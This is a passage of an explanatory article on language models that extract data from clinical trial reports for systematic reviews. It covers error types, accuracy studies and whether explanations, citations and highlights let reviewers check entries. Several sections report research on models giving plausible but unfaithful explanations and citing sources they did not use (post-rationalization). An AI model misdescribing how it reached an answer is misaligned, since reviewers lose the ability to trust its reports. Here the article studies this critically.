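# Explainable AI for checking automated data extraction in systematic reviews

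## Data extraction from trial reports and the errors reviewers look for

A systematic review uses explicit methods to gather, appraise and combine the research on a stated question. In medicine, the question is often whether a treatment works, and the research consists of randomised trials. Many reviews end in a meta-analysis, which pools the trials' results into one estimate. Before the results can be pooled, someone has to read each trial report (the published article with its tables, figures and supplements) and copy the facts the review needs into a standard form. This step, called data extraction or data abstraction, is slow, and people make many mistakes doing it. Language models now do part of it, and a human reviewer checks what they enter.

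Explainable AI refers to methods that show people something about how a model reached an answer, or about the evidence for it. In data extraction, these methods highlight passages, score the importance of words, give written reasons and indicate confidence. How useful they are to a reviewer depends on what can go wrong with an entry, which varies considerably across the extraction form.

### The form and the two routines

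An extraction form has a row for each trial, or for each arm of a trial (a group of people assigned to the same treatment), and a column for each item the review needs. Each filled cell is a value. Forms can be long, and *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 133 columns for prostate cancer trials. Each column's definition specifies the statistic, population, arm, time point and unit. A "not reported" label marks anything the article leaves out.

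The 2026 review *Efficacy and safety of pharmacological interventions for the treatment of cocaine use* collected four counts from every trial arm for each yes-or-no outcome: people randomised, people still in the trial at the end of treatment, people with outcome data and people with the event. For safety outcomes, the reviewers divided by the number randomised. For effectiveness outcomes, they divided by the number analysed if the trial report gave it, and otherwise by the number who completed treatment. Under these definitions, the correct denominator for the same trial arm could differ between outcomes.

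Review teams guard against mistakes in two ways. In verification, one person enters the values and a second checks them against the trial report. In independent extraction, the second person fills in the form without seeing the first person's answers, and the two then resolve any differences, with a third person if needed. The cocaine review used verification, and a person also made the final decision on every suggestion from the AI model in the team's software. *Mind–body exercise for symptom management in cancer*, a meta-analysis from the same year, used independent extraction.

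Guidelines favour having two people extract the most important data independently. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, quote Cochrane's standards, which call dual extraction "particularly important for outcome data" but do not require it for study characteristics. The US Institute of Medicine likewise wanted at least two people to work independently on quantitative and other critical data. The evidence for this advice is thin. Mathes and colleagues found only one experiment, by Buscemi and colleagues in 2006, that compared independent extraction with verification, in which a second person checks the first person's entries. It covered 30 trials. Independent extraction produced fewer errors, by 21.7%, which Mathes and colleagues call a risk difference in their text and a relative difference in their table.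 It took 49 minutes longer on average, and the pooled results hardly differed. A reviewer who checks a model's entries is doing verification, which produced more errors in that experiment.

### How a language model fills the form

Software first converts the PDF of the trial report into text, and some systems also produce an image of each page. The software then sends the model a prompt that contains this text and the column definitions. The model returns a value for each column in a fixed format, often with a supporting passage or a reason. The reviewer then accepts or edits the result.

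Systems differ in how they divide the work. In *AutoForest* (2026), which produces the charts that summarise a meta-analysis, the prompt specifies the intervention, the comparator and the outcome. The model must supply events and totals for each arm for a yes-or-no outcome such as death, or means, standard deviations and numbers of people for a measurement such as blood pressure. In *Hallucination vs interpretation*, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) had their model first give relevant quotations, then reason from them, then answer. *Kurate* (2026) collects candidates for a cell in one step and chooses the final value in another.

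A model cannot extract data it never receives, whatever its instructions. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) tested the commercial research assistant Elicit in 2024. Elicit could not read figures, so it could not extract a number that appeared only in a flow chart. The company has since added features, including extraction from tables.

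### Five kinds of value in an invented trial

An invented trial illustrates the different kinds of value. The investigators randomised 240 people, 120 of them to the drug, and analysed 118 of those 120. For the drug arm, the results table shows a mean change in the outcome score of -4.2 (SE 0.6) at 12 weeks and, beside it, -3.8 at 24 weeks. The reviewers need the 12-week result. According to the methods section, staff allocated people to the arms with sealed opaque envelopes. The investigators do not mention serious adverse events anywhere in the article or its supplements.

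| Kind of value | What the form asks for | Correct entry | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | Number of people randomised | 240 | A blank cell |
| Printed beside lookalikes | Mean change in the drug arm at 12 weeks | -4.2 | -3.8, the 24-week result |
| Derived by calculation | Standard deviation of that change | 6.5 | 0.6, the standard error |
| Judged | Whether the allocation was concealed | Yes, given the sealed opaque envelopes | "Unclear", after a missed sentence |
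| Not reported | Serious adverse events in the drug arm | "Not reported" | 0 |

A reviewer only has to find 240 to enter it. Entering -4.2 also requires choosing it over -3.8, which is in the next column, looks similar and has the same label. Taking a figure from the wrong arm or the wrong group of patients is the same kind of error, and 118 and 120 are also easy to confuse. The standard deviation of 6.5 does not appear in the trial report, so a reviewer cannot find it by searching.

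Allocation concealment means that the people enrolling patients cannot foresee which arm the next patient will enter. Sealed opaque envelopes are evidence of it. A stricter form might also require the envelopes to be numbered in sequence. The invented article has no information on numbering, so two careful reviewers could reach different verdicts from the same sentence.

Entering zero for serious adverse events would mean that the investigators looked for such events and found none, which a reader can't know from the article. Checking the entry "not reported" also takes more work than checking 240, because a reviewer can confirm 240 from one sentence but has to search the whole report to confirm an absence. Gaps like this are common in real trial reports. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), experts compared 150 trial reports with CONSORT,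 the standard checklist of what a trial report should contain. They found that 62.0% fell short on allocation concealment and 56.0% on recruitment dates.

### The standard error entered as a standard deviation

The 0.6 in the invented table is a standard error (SE), but the form asks for a standard deviation (SD). The SD describes how widely individual patients' changes vary around their mean, while the SE describes how precisely the trial has estimated that mean. The SE shrinks as the number of patients (n) grows, because SE = SD / √n. *Mind–body exercise for symptom management in cancer* rearranged this formula to convert SEs to SDs, using SD = SE × √n. For the drug arm, the SD is 0.6 × √118 = 6.5. Here n must be the 118 people analysed, not the 120 randomised, which would give 6.6.

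Suppose someone enters 0.6 as the SD. Meta-analysis software calculates the variance of the arm's mean as SD²/n. The correct entry gives 6.5²/118, or about 0.36, which is the square of the printed SE. The wrong entry gives 0.6²/118, or about 0.003, which makes the arm's variance 118 times too small.

The usual meta-analysis weights each trial by the inverse of the variance of its effect. The effect here is the difference between two arms, and its variance is the sum of the variances of the two means:

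weight = 1 / (SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

Suppose the comparison arm also has an SE of 0.6 and 118 people analysed, and the pool contains nine other trials that should each carry the same weight as this one. With the correct SDs, the variance of the effect is 0.72 and the trial supplies a tenth of the pooled result. If the SE is entered as the SD in both arms, which is likely when one heading in the table covers both, the variance falls to 0.006 and the trial's share rises to about 93%. The other nine trials then have little influence on the pooled estimate, which looks far more precise than it is. If the error occurs in the drug arm alone, the comparison arm still contributes its correct variance, and the share rises only to about 18%. A random-effects model reduces the distortion because it adds an allowance for real differences between trials to every trial's variance.

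When trials measure an outcome on different scales, reviewers divide each difference by its SD to obtain a standardised mean difference. Using the SE in place of the SD then inflates the effect itself, nearly elevenfold in the invented trial. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a published case from strength training research. Average squat weight in one study rose from 123 to 148 kg, and a meta-analysis reported a standardised effect of 14.1 because it divided this gain by an SE of 1.7 kg. With the SD of 7.7 kg, the effect is 3.1.

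Confusing the standard error with the standard deviation (SD) is an old mistake and still widespread. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists it among the most common data entry errors. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* (Sandercock, 2024) cites a review that found statistical errors in 45% of meta-analyses, most often this one. Kanellopoulou and colleagues advise peer reviewers to look for SDs very different from those of the other trials, and to recheck the trial that carries the most weight. Either check would probably expose the 0.6, but a glance at the results table would not, because the number does appear there, in the right row and under the right date.

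### How often people make mistakes

Mathes and colleagues searched the methodological literature up to the end of 2016 and found six studies of extraction errors or of what affects them. In the study by Horton and colleagues, median error rates were similar for reviewers with little, moderate and substantial experience, ranging from 24.3% to 26.4%. Somewhat more than half of the errors were inaccurate values, and the rest were omissions. Experience may matter more than it did in that study. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol for a trial of extraction software, describes pilot data in which less experienced people made more errors, especially in numerical results.

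Such errors can change a review's results. Gøtzsche and colleagues re-extracted data from two trials in each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the standardised mean difference for at least one of the two trials was off by more than 0.1. They then checked the pooled estimate in ten of the affected meta-analyses and found that seven were off by more than 0.1. Jones and colleagues had a statistician check the reviews of one Cochrane group. About half of the reviews contained errors, and roughly 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation. All the errors changed the summary results, but the investigators reported that none changed a review's conclusions.

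These rates are not directly comparable, since one study counts faulty cells and another counts shifts in a calculated effect. They are also old, but in a more recent audit, Xu and colleagues (2022), cited by Ahuja and colleagues, still could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials. A model can therefore make some errors and still match a single human reviewer.

### How accurate models are on their own

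The figures that follow are for models working alone, with no person checking the entries. The commercial models among them have all been superseded, so the performance levels are out of date. But the order of values from easiest to hardest to extract looks much the same in models from 2024 and from the end of 2025.

Models extract plain descriptive facts most accurately. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. Both models were fully correct on every study characteristic, such as the journal and the study design. Both were correct on 85.7% of outcomes and on 68.8% of the details of the repeat operation. Individually, each model was correct in about 85% of all 384 fields. The marking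 was strict, since a correct mean with a missing range counted as only partly correct. The abstract states that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, found a wider gap when they tested models from 2024 on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. ChatGPT-4o extracted background items without error in 81.6% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 90.2% and Claude 3 Sonnet in 92.4%. For outcome data, the figures were 64.4%, 27.8% and 80.7%. Asking Gemini to review its own answer raised its outcome figure to 63.0%, which suggests that much of its failure came from incomplete answers. Bianchi and colleagues saw the same contrast in Elicit, which described the study design more fully than the human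 reviewers in all 20 trials but gave only part of the treatment effects in 19.

When a trial report contains several similar values, extraction errors seem to come from choosing the wrong one. In *Kurate*, the correct number of people analysed was among the system's candidates for all 23 trial publications, but the system chose it as the final value in only 18. For the summary statistic of an outcome, the correct value was among the candidates in 28 of 30 cases and was chosen in 23. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with the mistakes that Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) describe from 58 trials in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*. One model gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17, and another entry gave the percentage of men in the whole trial instead of in the intervention group.

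Studies in this area seldom score derived values separately. Li and colleagues mention a case where a model listed individual bone density readings instead of the combined mean that the meta-analysis needed.

Results on judged values depend heavily on the question. The models that Li and colleagues tested (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3) retrieved between 70% and 78% of the items on risk of bias, such as blinding and randomisation, which trial reports tend to describe in standard words. In the CONSORT evaluation, models had the harder task of deciding whether a report meets each checklist requirement. The best of the 16 models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of about 0.28 against the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 reached 0.26.

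Omissions are the most common error in most of these studies. Li and colleagues classed 87.8% of all errors as missing fields and 10.3% as incorrect values. Their models found 21% to 45% of the statistical results with a general prompt, and 38% to 76% with a prompt that named the outcomes of interest. More than 80% of the values the models entered were correct with either prompt. The paper gives the length of the trial reports as 775 to 3,871 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very short for full articles, so the models may have missed some results because they never received that part of the text. Oami and colleagues also found that most errors on outcomes were missing data and few were invented numbers.

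Incorrect values can also outnumber missing ones. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, tested a commercial platform on studies of the costs of pancreatic cancer. On average, 72.9% of items were correct, 13.4% were incorrect and 7.9% were missing, and none were invented. The difference matters to reviewers because an incorrect value is at least there to be noticed, while an omission leaves an empty cell.

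Ahuja and colleagues report the most favourable overall figure. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights that runs on a single graphics processor, scored 89.0% across their 133 columns when it read each prostate cancer trial without further help. Another AI model marked the answers and gave partial credit for incomplete ones, so the score is not directly comparable with the stricter counts from the surgical studies.

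### Disagreements about what the form means

Accuracy studies of this kind mark a model wrong when its answer differs from a human reference. But the reference can also be wrong. Ahuja and colleagues found that 0.8% of their clinicians' values contradicted the page cited for them. Evidence from Long and colleagues indicates that neither side is wrong in a much larger share of disagreements.

Long and colleagues took a published scoping review, a broad survey that maps a field without necessarily pooling results, and had GPT-4o answer its 17 extraction questions for each of its 187 papers. Of the 3,179 pairs of AI and human answers, 769 (24.2%) differed. They then used a second AI model, GPT-5-mini, to check each differing answer against the source paper. The AI answer was inaccurate in 48 cases, or 1.51% of all pairs, and the human answer in 139, or 4.37%. In 330 pairs both answers were complete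 and justifiable. Most of the remaining differences involved missing detail or a choice between neighbouring categories.

The number of disagreements, and whether both answers could be right, varied by question. The humans' and the model's summaries of a study's results differed for 83 papers, but both summaries were sound for 73 of these. They disagreed on nine papers about whether the study had used natural language processing, and in each case at least one answer was wrong. For five questions on 30 papers, two sets of human answers were available, and the humans agreed with each other no better than the model agreed with them.

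The low error rate for AI has several limitations. Long and colleagues had refined their prompts on the same papers until agreement with the human answers stopped improving. They looked for errors only where the answers differed, so they would not have counted a mistake that the model and the humans shared. They have also applied for a patent on the workflow. Most importantly, the review was about AI in medical education. Its questions called for descriptions and categories, never for a mean change with its standard deviation, so the 1.51% error rate does not estimate how often a model gets a trial's numbers wrong.

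The point about definitions also applies to trials. Carroll and colleagues, in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (2013), compared three reviews that used the same eight trials of hip replacement. They distinguished errors from differences of selection, where reviewers had chosen different figures for the same outcome. Mathes and colleagues reported that, with Carroll and colleagues' own review as the standard, differences of selection affected between 8% and 42% of the data, depending on the outcome and the review, and errors affected between 8% and 17%.

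In the invented trial, the column "number of people in the drug arm" is also ambiguous. One reviewer enters 120, the number assigned to the drug, and another enters 118, the number whose results were analysed. Both have read the trial report correctly, and rereading it won't settle the disagreement, because they differ on what the column means. Changing the wording to "number analysed at 12 weeks" would be enough to fix this. Clearer wording also helps models. When Ahuja and colleagues revised their column definitions over three rounds and left the other instructions alone, the accuracy of their full system rose from 89.9% to 91.0%.

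## What makes an explanation checkable

With clear column definitions, a reviewer knows what to look for but still has to decide whether the model has found it. How much an explanation helps depends on which question the reviewer wants to answer.

### Four questions about an entry

A reviewer may want to know four things about an entry:

- Is the value right? It is right if a careful person would enter it from the trial report under the form's definition.
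- Does the passage support it? A source passage supports a value when the passage, read with its headings and footnotes, establishes what the form asks for.
- Does anything elsewhere in the report add to the passage or contradict it?
- Is this really how the model reached the value? An explanation that truly describes what produced the answer is faithful, whether or not the answer is right.

The answers can come apart, as four entries from the invented trial illustrate. Some of the details are new.

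| Entry and explanation | Right value? | Does the passage support it? | Rest of the report | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 randomised, from a paragraph on the planned sample size | Yes | No, a target is not a count | Confirms 240 | Yes |
| -3.8 at 12 weeks, "from the right-hand column of the results table" | No | No, that column is for 24 weeks | Gives -4.2 for 12 weeks | Yes |
| -4.2 at 12 weeks, from the table cell, though the model copied it from the abstract | Yes | Yes | No conflict | No |
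| Allocation concealed, from the sentence on sealed opaque envelopes | No | Yes, taken alone | Staff at one hospital opened envelopes early | Yes |

The value 240 is correct only because the trial happened to meet its recruitment target, and a reviewer who read only the highlighted paragraph would have good reason to reject it. The explanation for -3.8 accurately describes how the model got the value and helps the reviewer by leading them to a column with the wrong heading, but an accurate explanation does not make the value correct. The explanation for -4.2 misdescribes how the model got the value, but the reviewer can still confirm it from the table cell.

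No passage can support the entry "not reported" for serious adverse events, and failing to find something is only weak evidence that it is absent. Ahuja and colleagues had an AI verifier read each trial independently and try to reproduce the extracted values. In a version of their system that kept only the values the verifier reproduced, 53% of the discarded values were correct.

Researchers divide these questions in different ways. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing the evidence behind generated answers, separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited documents are the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. None of these scores covers contradictions elsewhere. In *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026), expert reviewers counted an extracted field as correct only if the value matched the article and the evidence explicitly supported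 it without inference. The 240 in the table would fail that test, and a correctly calculated standard deviation might too. An error analysis in *Cite Pretrain* (2025) found that one model gave a wrong answer with a correct citation in 6.2% of cases.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Three of the four questions are about the trial report. The other is how the model reached its value, which people are poorly placed to judge. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example,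 a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but the highlights do not show how the model works. Users also could not confirm in any single case that the link between highlights and correct answers holds, and they would have no warning if it stopped.

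Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness because they do not expect anyone to produce a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation simplifies the model's process and so loses information. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

Explanations of extracted data can also be plausible but wrong. For example, a model might explain a value by saying, "The results table gives the standard deviation as 0.6." If this is false, a reviewer can see that from the table's heading without knowing anything about the model.

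Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They used mathematical and factual questions, with language models as most of the readers. They split the right and wrong answers by whether readers had judged them correctly without the justification, then averaged readers' accuracy with the justification across the four groups. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5. Justifications from more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because readers did worse at judging those models' wrong answers. Changing the style of a justification did not help, but adding outside information, such as fact-checking results, did. In data extraction, the trial report can supply that information.

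### Correct and faithful citations

Citations can also be plausible without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to agree. The paper calls this post-rationalization. The output looks the same as if the model had used the document. The paper's definition of faithfulness includes correctness, so a citation isn't faithful if the model used the cited passage but misread it, as with the -3.8 above.

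To look for post-rationalization, they gave questions and retrieved passages to Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources. They then copied a few words of its answer into a different passage and asked again. When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if that passage was random and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and assumed that the added words do not change how it arrives at its answer.

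Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared the results with runs in which they planted no words. The planted words attracted the citation for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on web text. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing the altered passage could also be read as obedience, because they had instructed the model to answer only from the passages and that passage did contain the planted words.

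Judged by the rates alone, these experiments look more worrying for reviewers than they are. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead of the article on Ledger. They argue that the matching words would reassure a reader, and this is a fair warning about skimming. But someone who reads the plot summary properly can see that it does not establish who played the part. Readers cannot detect when a model correctly cites a document it never used, but in that case the document still supports the answer.

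### Verifying the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They consider faithfulness less important for a single decision. In their main example, finding out whether a maze has a way through can take a long search, but checking a drawn path takes little time. They compare the path to a certificate in computer science, which is a proposed solution that is quick to check even when the problem is hard to solve.

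The maze also illustrates the limits of verification. If a drawn path runs through a wall, another path may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld predict that a path to the recommended exit will not help much, but the shortest paths to all three would.

The invented trial has an example of each case. The sentence reporting that 240 people were randomised is like a complete path. The 12-week result is like the nearest exit, because the cell containing -4.2 does not by itself show that it is the right cell, but a view of both columns with their headings does. "Not reported" is like the claim that a maze has no way through, which no single path can prove.

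Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the person and AI together clearly outperformed either alone, and these were the five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. They classified the studies after the results were published, so the table is more useful as an illustration of their thesis than as a test of it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the thesis. Let X be the facts of a case, Y the model's prediction and Z an explanation computed from the two. If R is the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the given information, then

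R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

The explanation contains no information beyond X and Y, so it adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker. It can still help real people, who miss things, by revealing the answer or helping them use information already in the case. Guo and colleagues argue that verifiability is the same as usefulness only when the explanation itself reveals the answer.

In one experiment, later reanalysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights don't help anyone verify a prediction, but people can improve simply by agreeing more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are. The result doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's argument, because they require the person and the AI together to outperform either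 one alone, and they list this experiment among the failures.

Guo and colleagues' point applies to data extraction in one respect. A notice that the model often confuses standard errors with standard deviations does not verify any entry, but it could prompt a reviewer to recheck the relevant table headings.

### The cost of checking

A verifiable explanation helps only if someone checks it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, as a choice. People weigh the effort of doing the task or verifying the answer against the ease of accepting it. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

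The account can be simplified to an inequality. A person checks an entry when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the entry is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error gets through and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that 10% of entries are wrong, a check catches 90% of errors, and an error that slips through costs the reviewer 30 minutes later. A check is then worth up to 2.7 minutes. Following a highlight to the number randomised takes perhaps 20 seconds, so the reviewer does it. Searching the article and its supplements for adverse events takes far longer, so the reviewer is tempted to skip it. If the model improves and only 1% of entries are wrong, a check is worth about 16 seconds, and even the highlight is no longer worth following. The reviewer's calculation may also leave out most of the loss, which falls on the people who use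 the review.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by having 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people relied on the AI's wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

Mazes have definite answers and a path is easy to draw, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that the account can explain why explanations do not always help, but argues that its limitations prevent it from generalising to human-AI collaboration. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who influence one another. The effort of verification was a main driver of over-reliance in the riskiest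 settings, yet reducing that effort did not reduce the harm from over-reliance. When verification was highly visible to others, almost everyone verified. The simulated people and their checks are highly simplified, but the result gives reason to doubt that convenient highlights are enough.

### Three conditions

These arguments suggest a definition. An explanation is checkable if it meets three conditions:

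- The reviewer can settle whether it is true by looking at the trial report.
- Its truth bears on whether the value is right.
- Checking it costs less than extracting the value afresh.

An explanation is checkable if a reviewer can confirm it from the trial report, it bears on the extracted value, and checking it takes less work than repeating the extraction. A calculation can meet all three conditions. For a standard deviation of 6.5, the software could show the heading that identifies 0.6 as a standard error, the sentence that gives 118 people analysed, and the formula 0.6 × √118. Other explanations fail at least one condition. A reviewer can't use the trial report to confirm that "the model relied mainly on the results table". "The article contains a results table" is easy to confirm but has no bearing on the value. "The article and its supplements never mention serious adverse events"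 is relevant, but checking it means doing the extraction again.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set a stricter standard for relevance, counting a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error, however the model responds. Their example is a conference schedule with J requirements, such as room bookings. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, checking one at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J. Confirming that a number appears in the highlighted cell is a poor check by this standard because the wrong value, -3.8, passes as easily as the correct one, -4.2. Reading the column heading is better because it exposes the error.

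Their model also accounts for human mistakes. Each extra check makes a wrong claim less likely to pass, but it also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a correct one by mistake. If a reviewer carries out each step correctly 95% of the time, the guaranteed minimum chance that a correct entry passes five steps is only about 77%, even if the AI supplies everything the reviewer needs. Breaking an explanation into many small steps therefore raises the risk of rejecting a correct entry, even when each step is easy.

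### Pointing to the report or to the model

An explanation can direct a reviewer to evidence in the trial report or describe the workings of the model. Designers can also offer both, as in the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), where participants saw which parts of the evidence had affected the AI's certainty and could also open the evidence itself. The argument for pointing reviewers to the report has three premises:

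1. The reviewer's task is to decide which value the trial report gives under the form's definition.
2. The trial report is at hand and settles this.
3. A reviewer can compare a passage with the report, but has nothing to compare with a claim about the model's workings.

If these are true, an explanation for a reviewer should point to the report.

The description of the task is accurate for a single entry if the definition is clear. It is less complete for a whole review, because the team also has to decide whether to keep using the model, and for which columns, and those decisions are partly about the model.

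The claim that the trial report determines the correct value is weaker. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, researchers repeated the extraction behind published meta-analyses and compared 46 effect estimates with the originals. Leaving aside trivial software differences, 19 (41%) did not match. Only three mismatches came from reviewer errors, while seven came from reading values off plots and eight from incomplete descriptions of how the original reviewers chose among results. The cause of the remaining mismatch was unknown. Values can be read from a plot only approximately, and when the selection rule is incomplete, the trial report may contain several acceptable values.

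Items that require judgement are harder still to check. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared reviewers' ratings of 40 trials with published Cochrane ratings. The two sets of ratings agreed on 80% of trials for the randomisation process, which includes allocation concealment, and on 67.5% for the measurement of outcomes. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, which used an older rating tool, found almost no agreement beyond chance on the overall risk of bias in physical therapy trials (kappa 0.02). Agreement was much better (kappa 0.62) on how investigators had generated the random sequence, which is closer to a plain fact.

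Zhang and colleagues exclude claims without a definite truth value from their model. A review team cannot exclude items that require judgment, but it can split each one into a factual part and a judgment. For example, a passage can show that the staff used sealed opaque envelopes, but the team has to supply the criterion for whether that is enough.

There is good evidence that a reviewer cannot check claims about the model's workings. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones affected the decision to cite. That decision relied heavily on matching names between the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The study tested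 only one small model on one-fact questions, but its method required access to the model's internals, which users of commercial extraction services do not have.

A reviewer can catch an error by comparing a passage with the report, but can also misread the passage. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns of the danger when physicians read a citation as supporting an incorrect answer.

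The best argument for explanations of the model is that reviewers encounter the same model repeatedly. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may, over time, help people learn what a model can do. If reviewers knew that a model tended to take the last column whenever a table covered several dates, they could check every such table in the review. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to state the rule an AI used to classify examples. Fourteen succeeded when the explanations they had seen were 100% correct, 17 when they were 85% correct, four at 70% and two at 55%.

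Language models' descriptions of their own reasoning also carry some of this information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with explanations. Other models then predicted the answers to similar cases, with and without seeing the explanation. Mayne and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

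gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the new case wrong. The predictors were models rather than people, and the tasks did not involve reading trial reports, so the benefit to a reviewer is uncertain.

Reviewers can also learn a model's tendencies without an explanation of how it works. If they record each correction and its cause, they will notice after a few trials if the model tends to enter 24-week results for 12-week outcomes. A faithful explanation could reveal this tendency sooner, perhaps before it causes an error, but reviewers would still have to confirm it against the trial reports.

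## Highlighted source passages

Highlighting is the simplest way to direct a reviewer to the relevant passage in a trial report. The software opens the article next to the extraction form and marks the sentence, table cell or figure region given as the source of a value. It may find that passage by using a quotation the model copied, running a text search, or having a second model read the page. The reviewer's grounds for accepting the value depend on which method the software used.

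### Copied quotations

Many systems ask the model to quote its source. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sends the model up to 400,000 characters of an article, with page markers, and asks for a value, word-for-word excerpts and page numbers for each field. Ordinary software then searches the article for the excerpts. If it finds at least one, it labels the field "verified" and stores the first excerpt it found, with its page. Otherwise it labels the field "unverified".

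The search is necessary because models do not always copy exactly. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which concerns citations in research papers, warns that a model may paraphrase or shorten the sentences it returns, and adds a step that matches each one to a sentence in the source. Prompts can also help. Those in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) forbid paraphrase and ask for the caption whenever a table is relevant.

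A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the article. Xue and colleagues note that their "verified" label does not mean that the excerpt supports the value, or that it covers every value in a field that holds several. If a form asks for all the serious adverse events in a trial and the model lists two of nine, the field can still get the label from one genuine quotation. *TASCopilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for neutron-scattering research, treats a located quotation the same way and leaves a person to judge whether it supports the claim. In the invented trial, a model that wrongly enters -3.8 as the 12-week result can still quote the table cell exactly.

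### From quotation to highlight

A PDF stores text as fragments with positions on the page, and the fragments need not correspond to words or sentences. Software therefore has to work out which fragments make up a quotation before it can highlight anything. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFs*, do this in four steps:

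1. Convert the quotation and the page text to a common form, for example by treating every type of dash and minus sign as the same character, and record which fragment each character came from.
2. Search for an exact match.
3. If there is none and the quotation has at least five words, look for a stretch of the page that has most of the same words in the same order.
4. Trace the matching characters back to their fragments and draw rectangles around those characters alone.

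The third step uses a score:

score = words shared in the same order / words in the longer of the two texts

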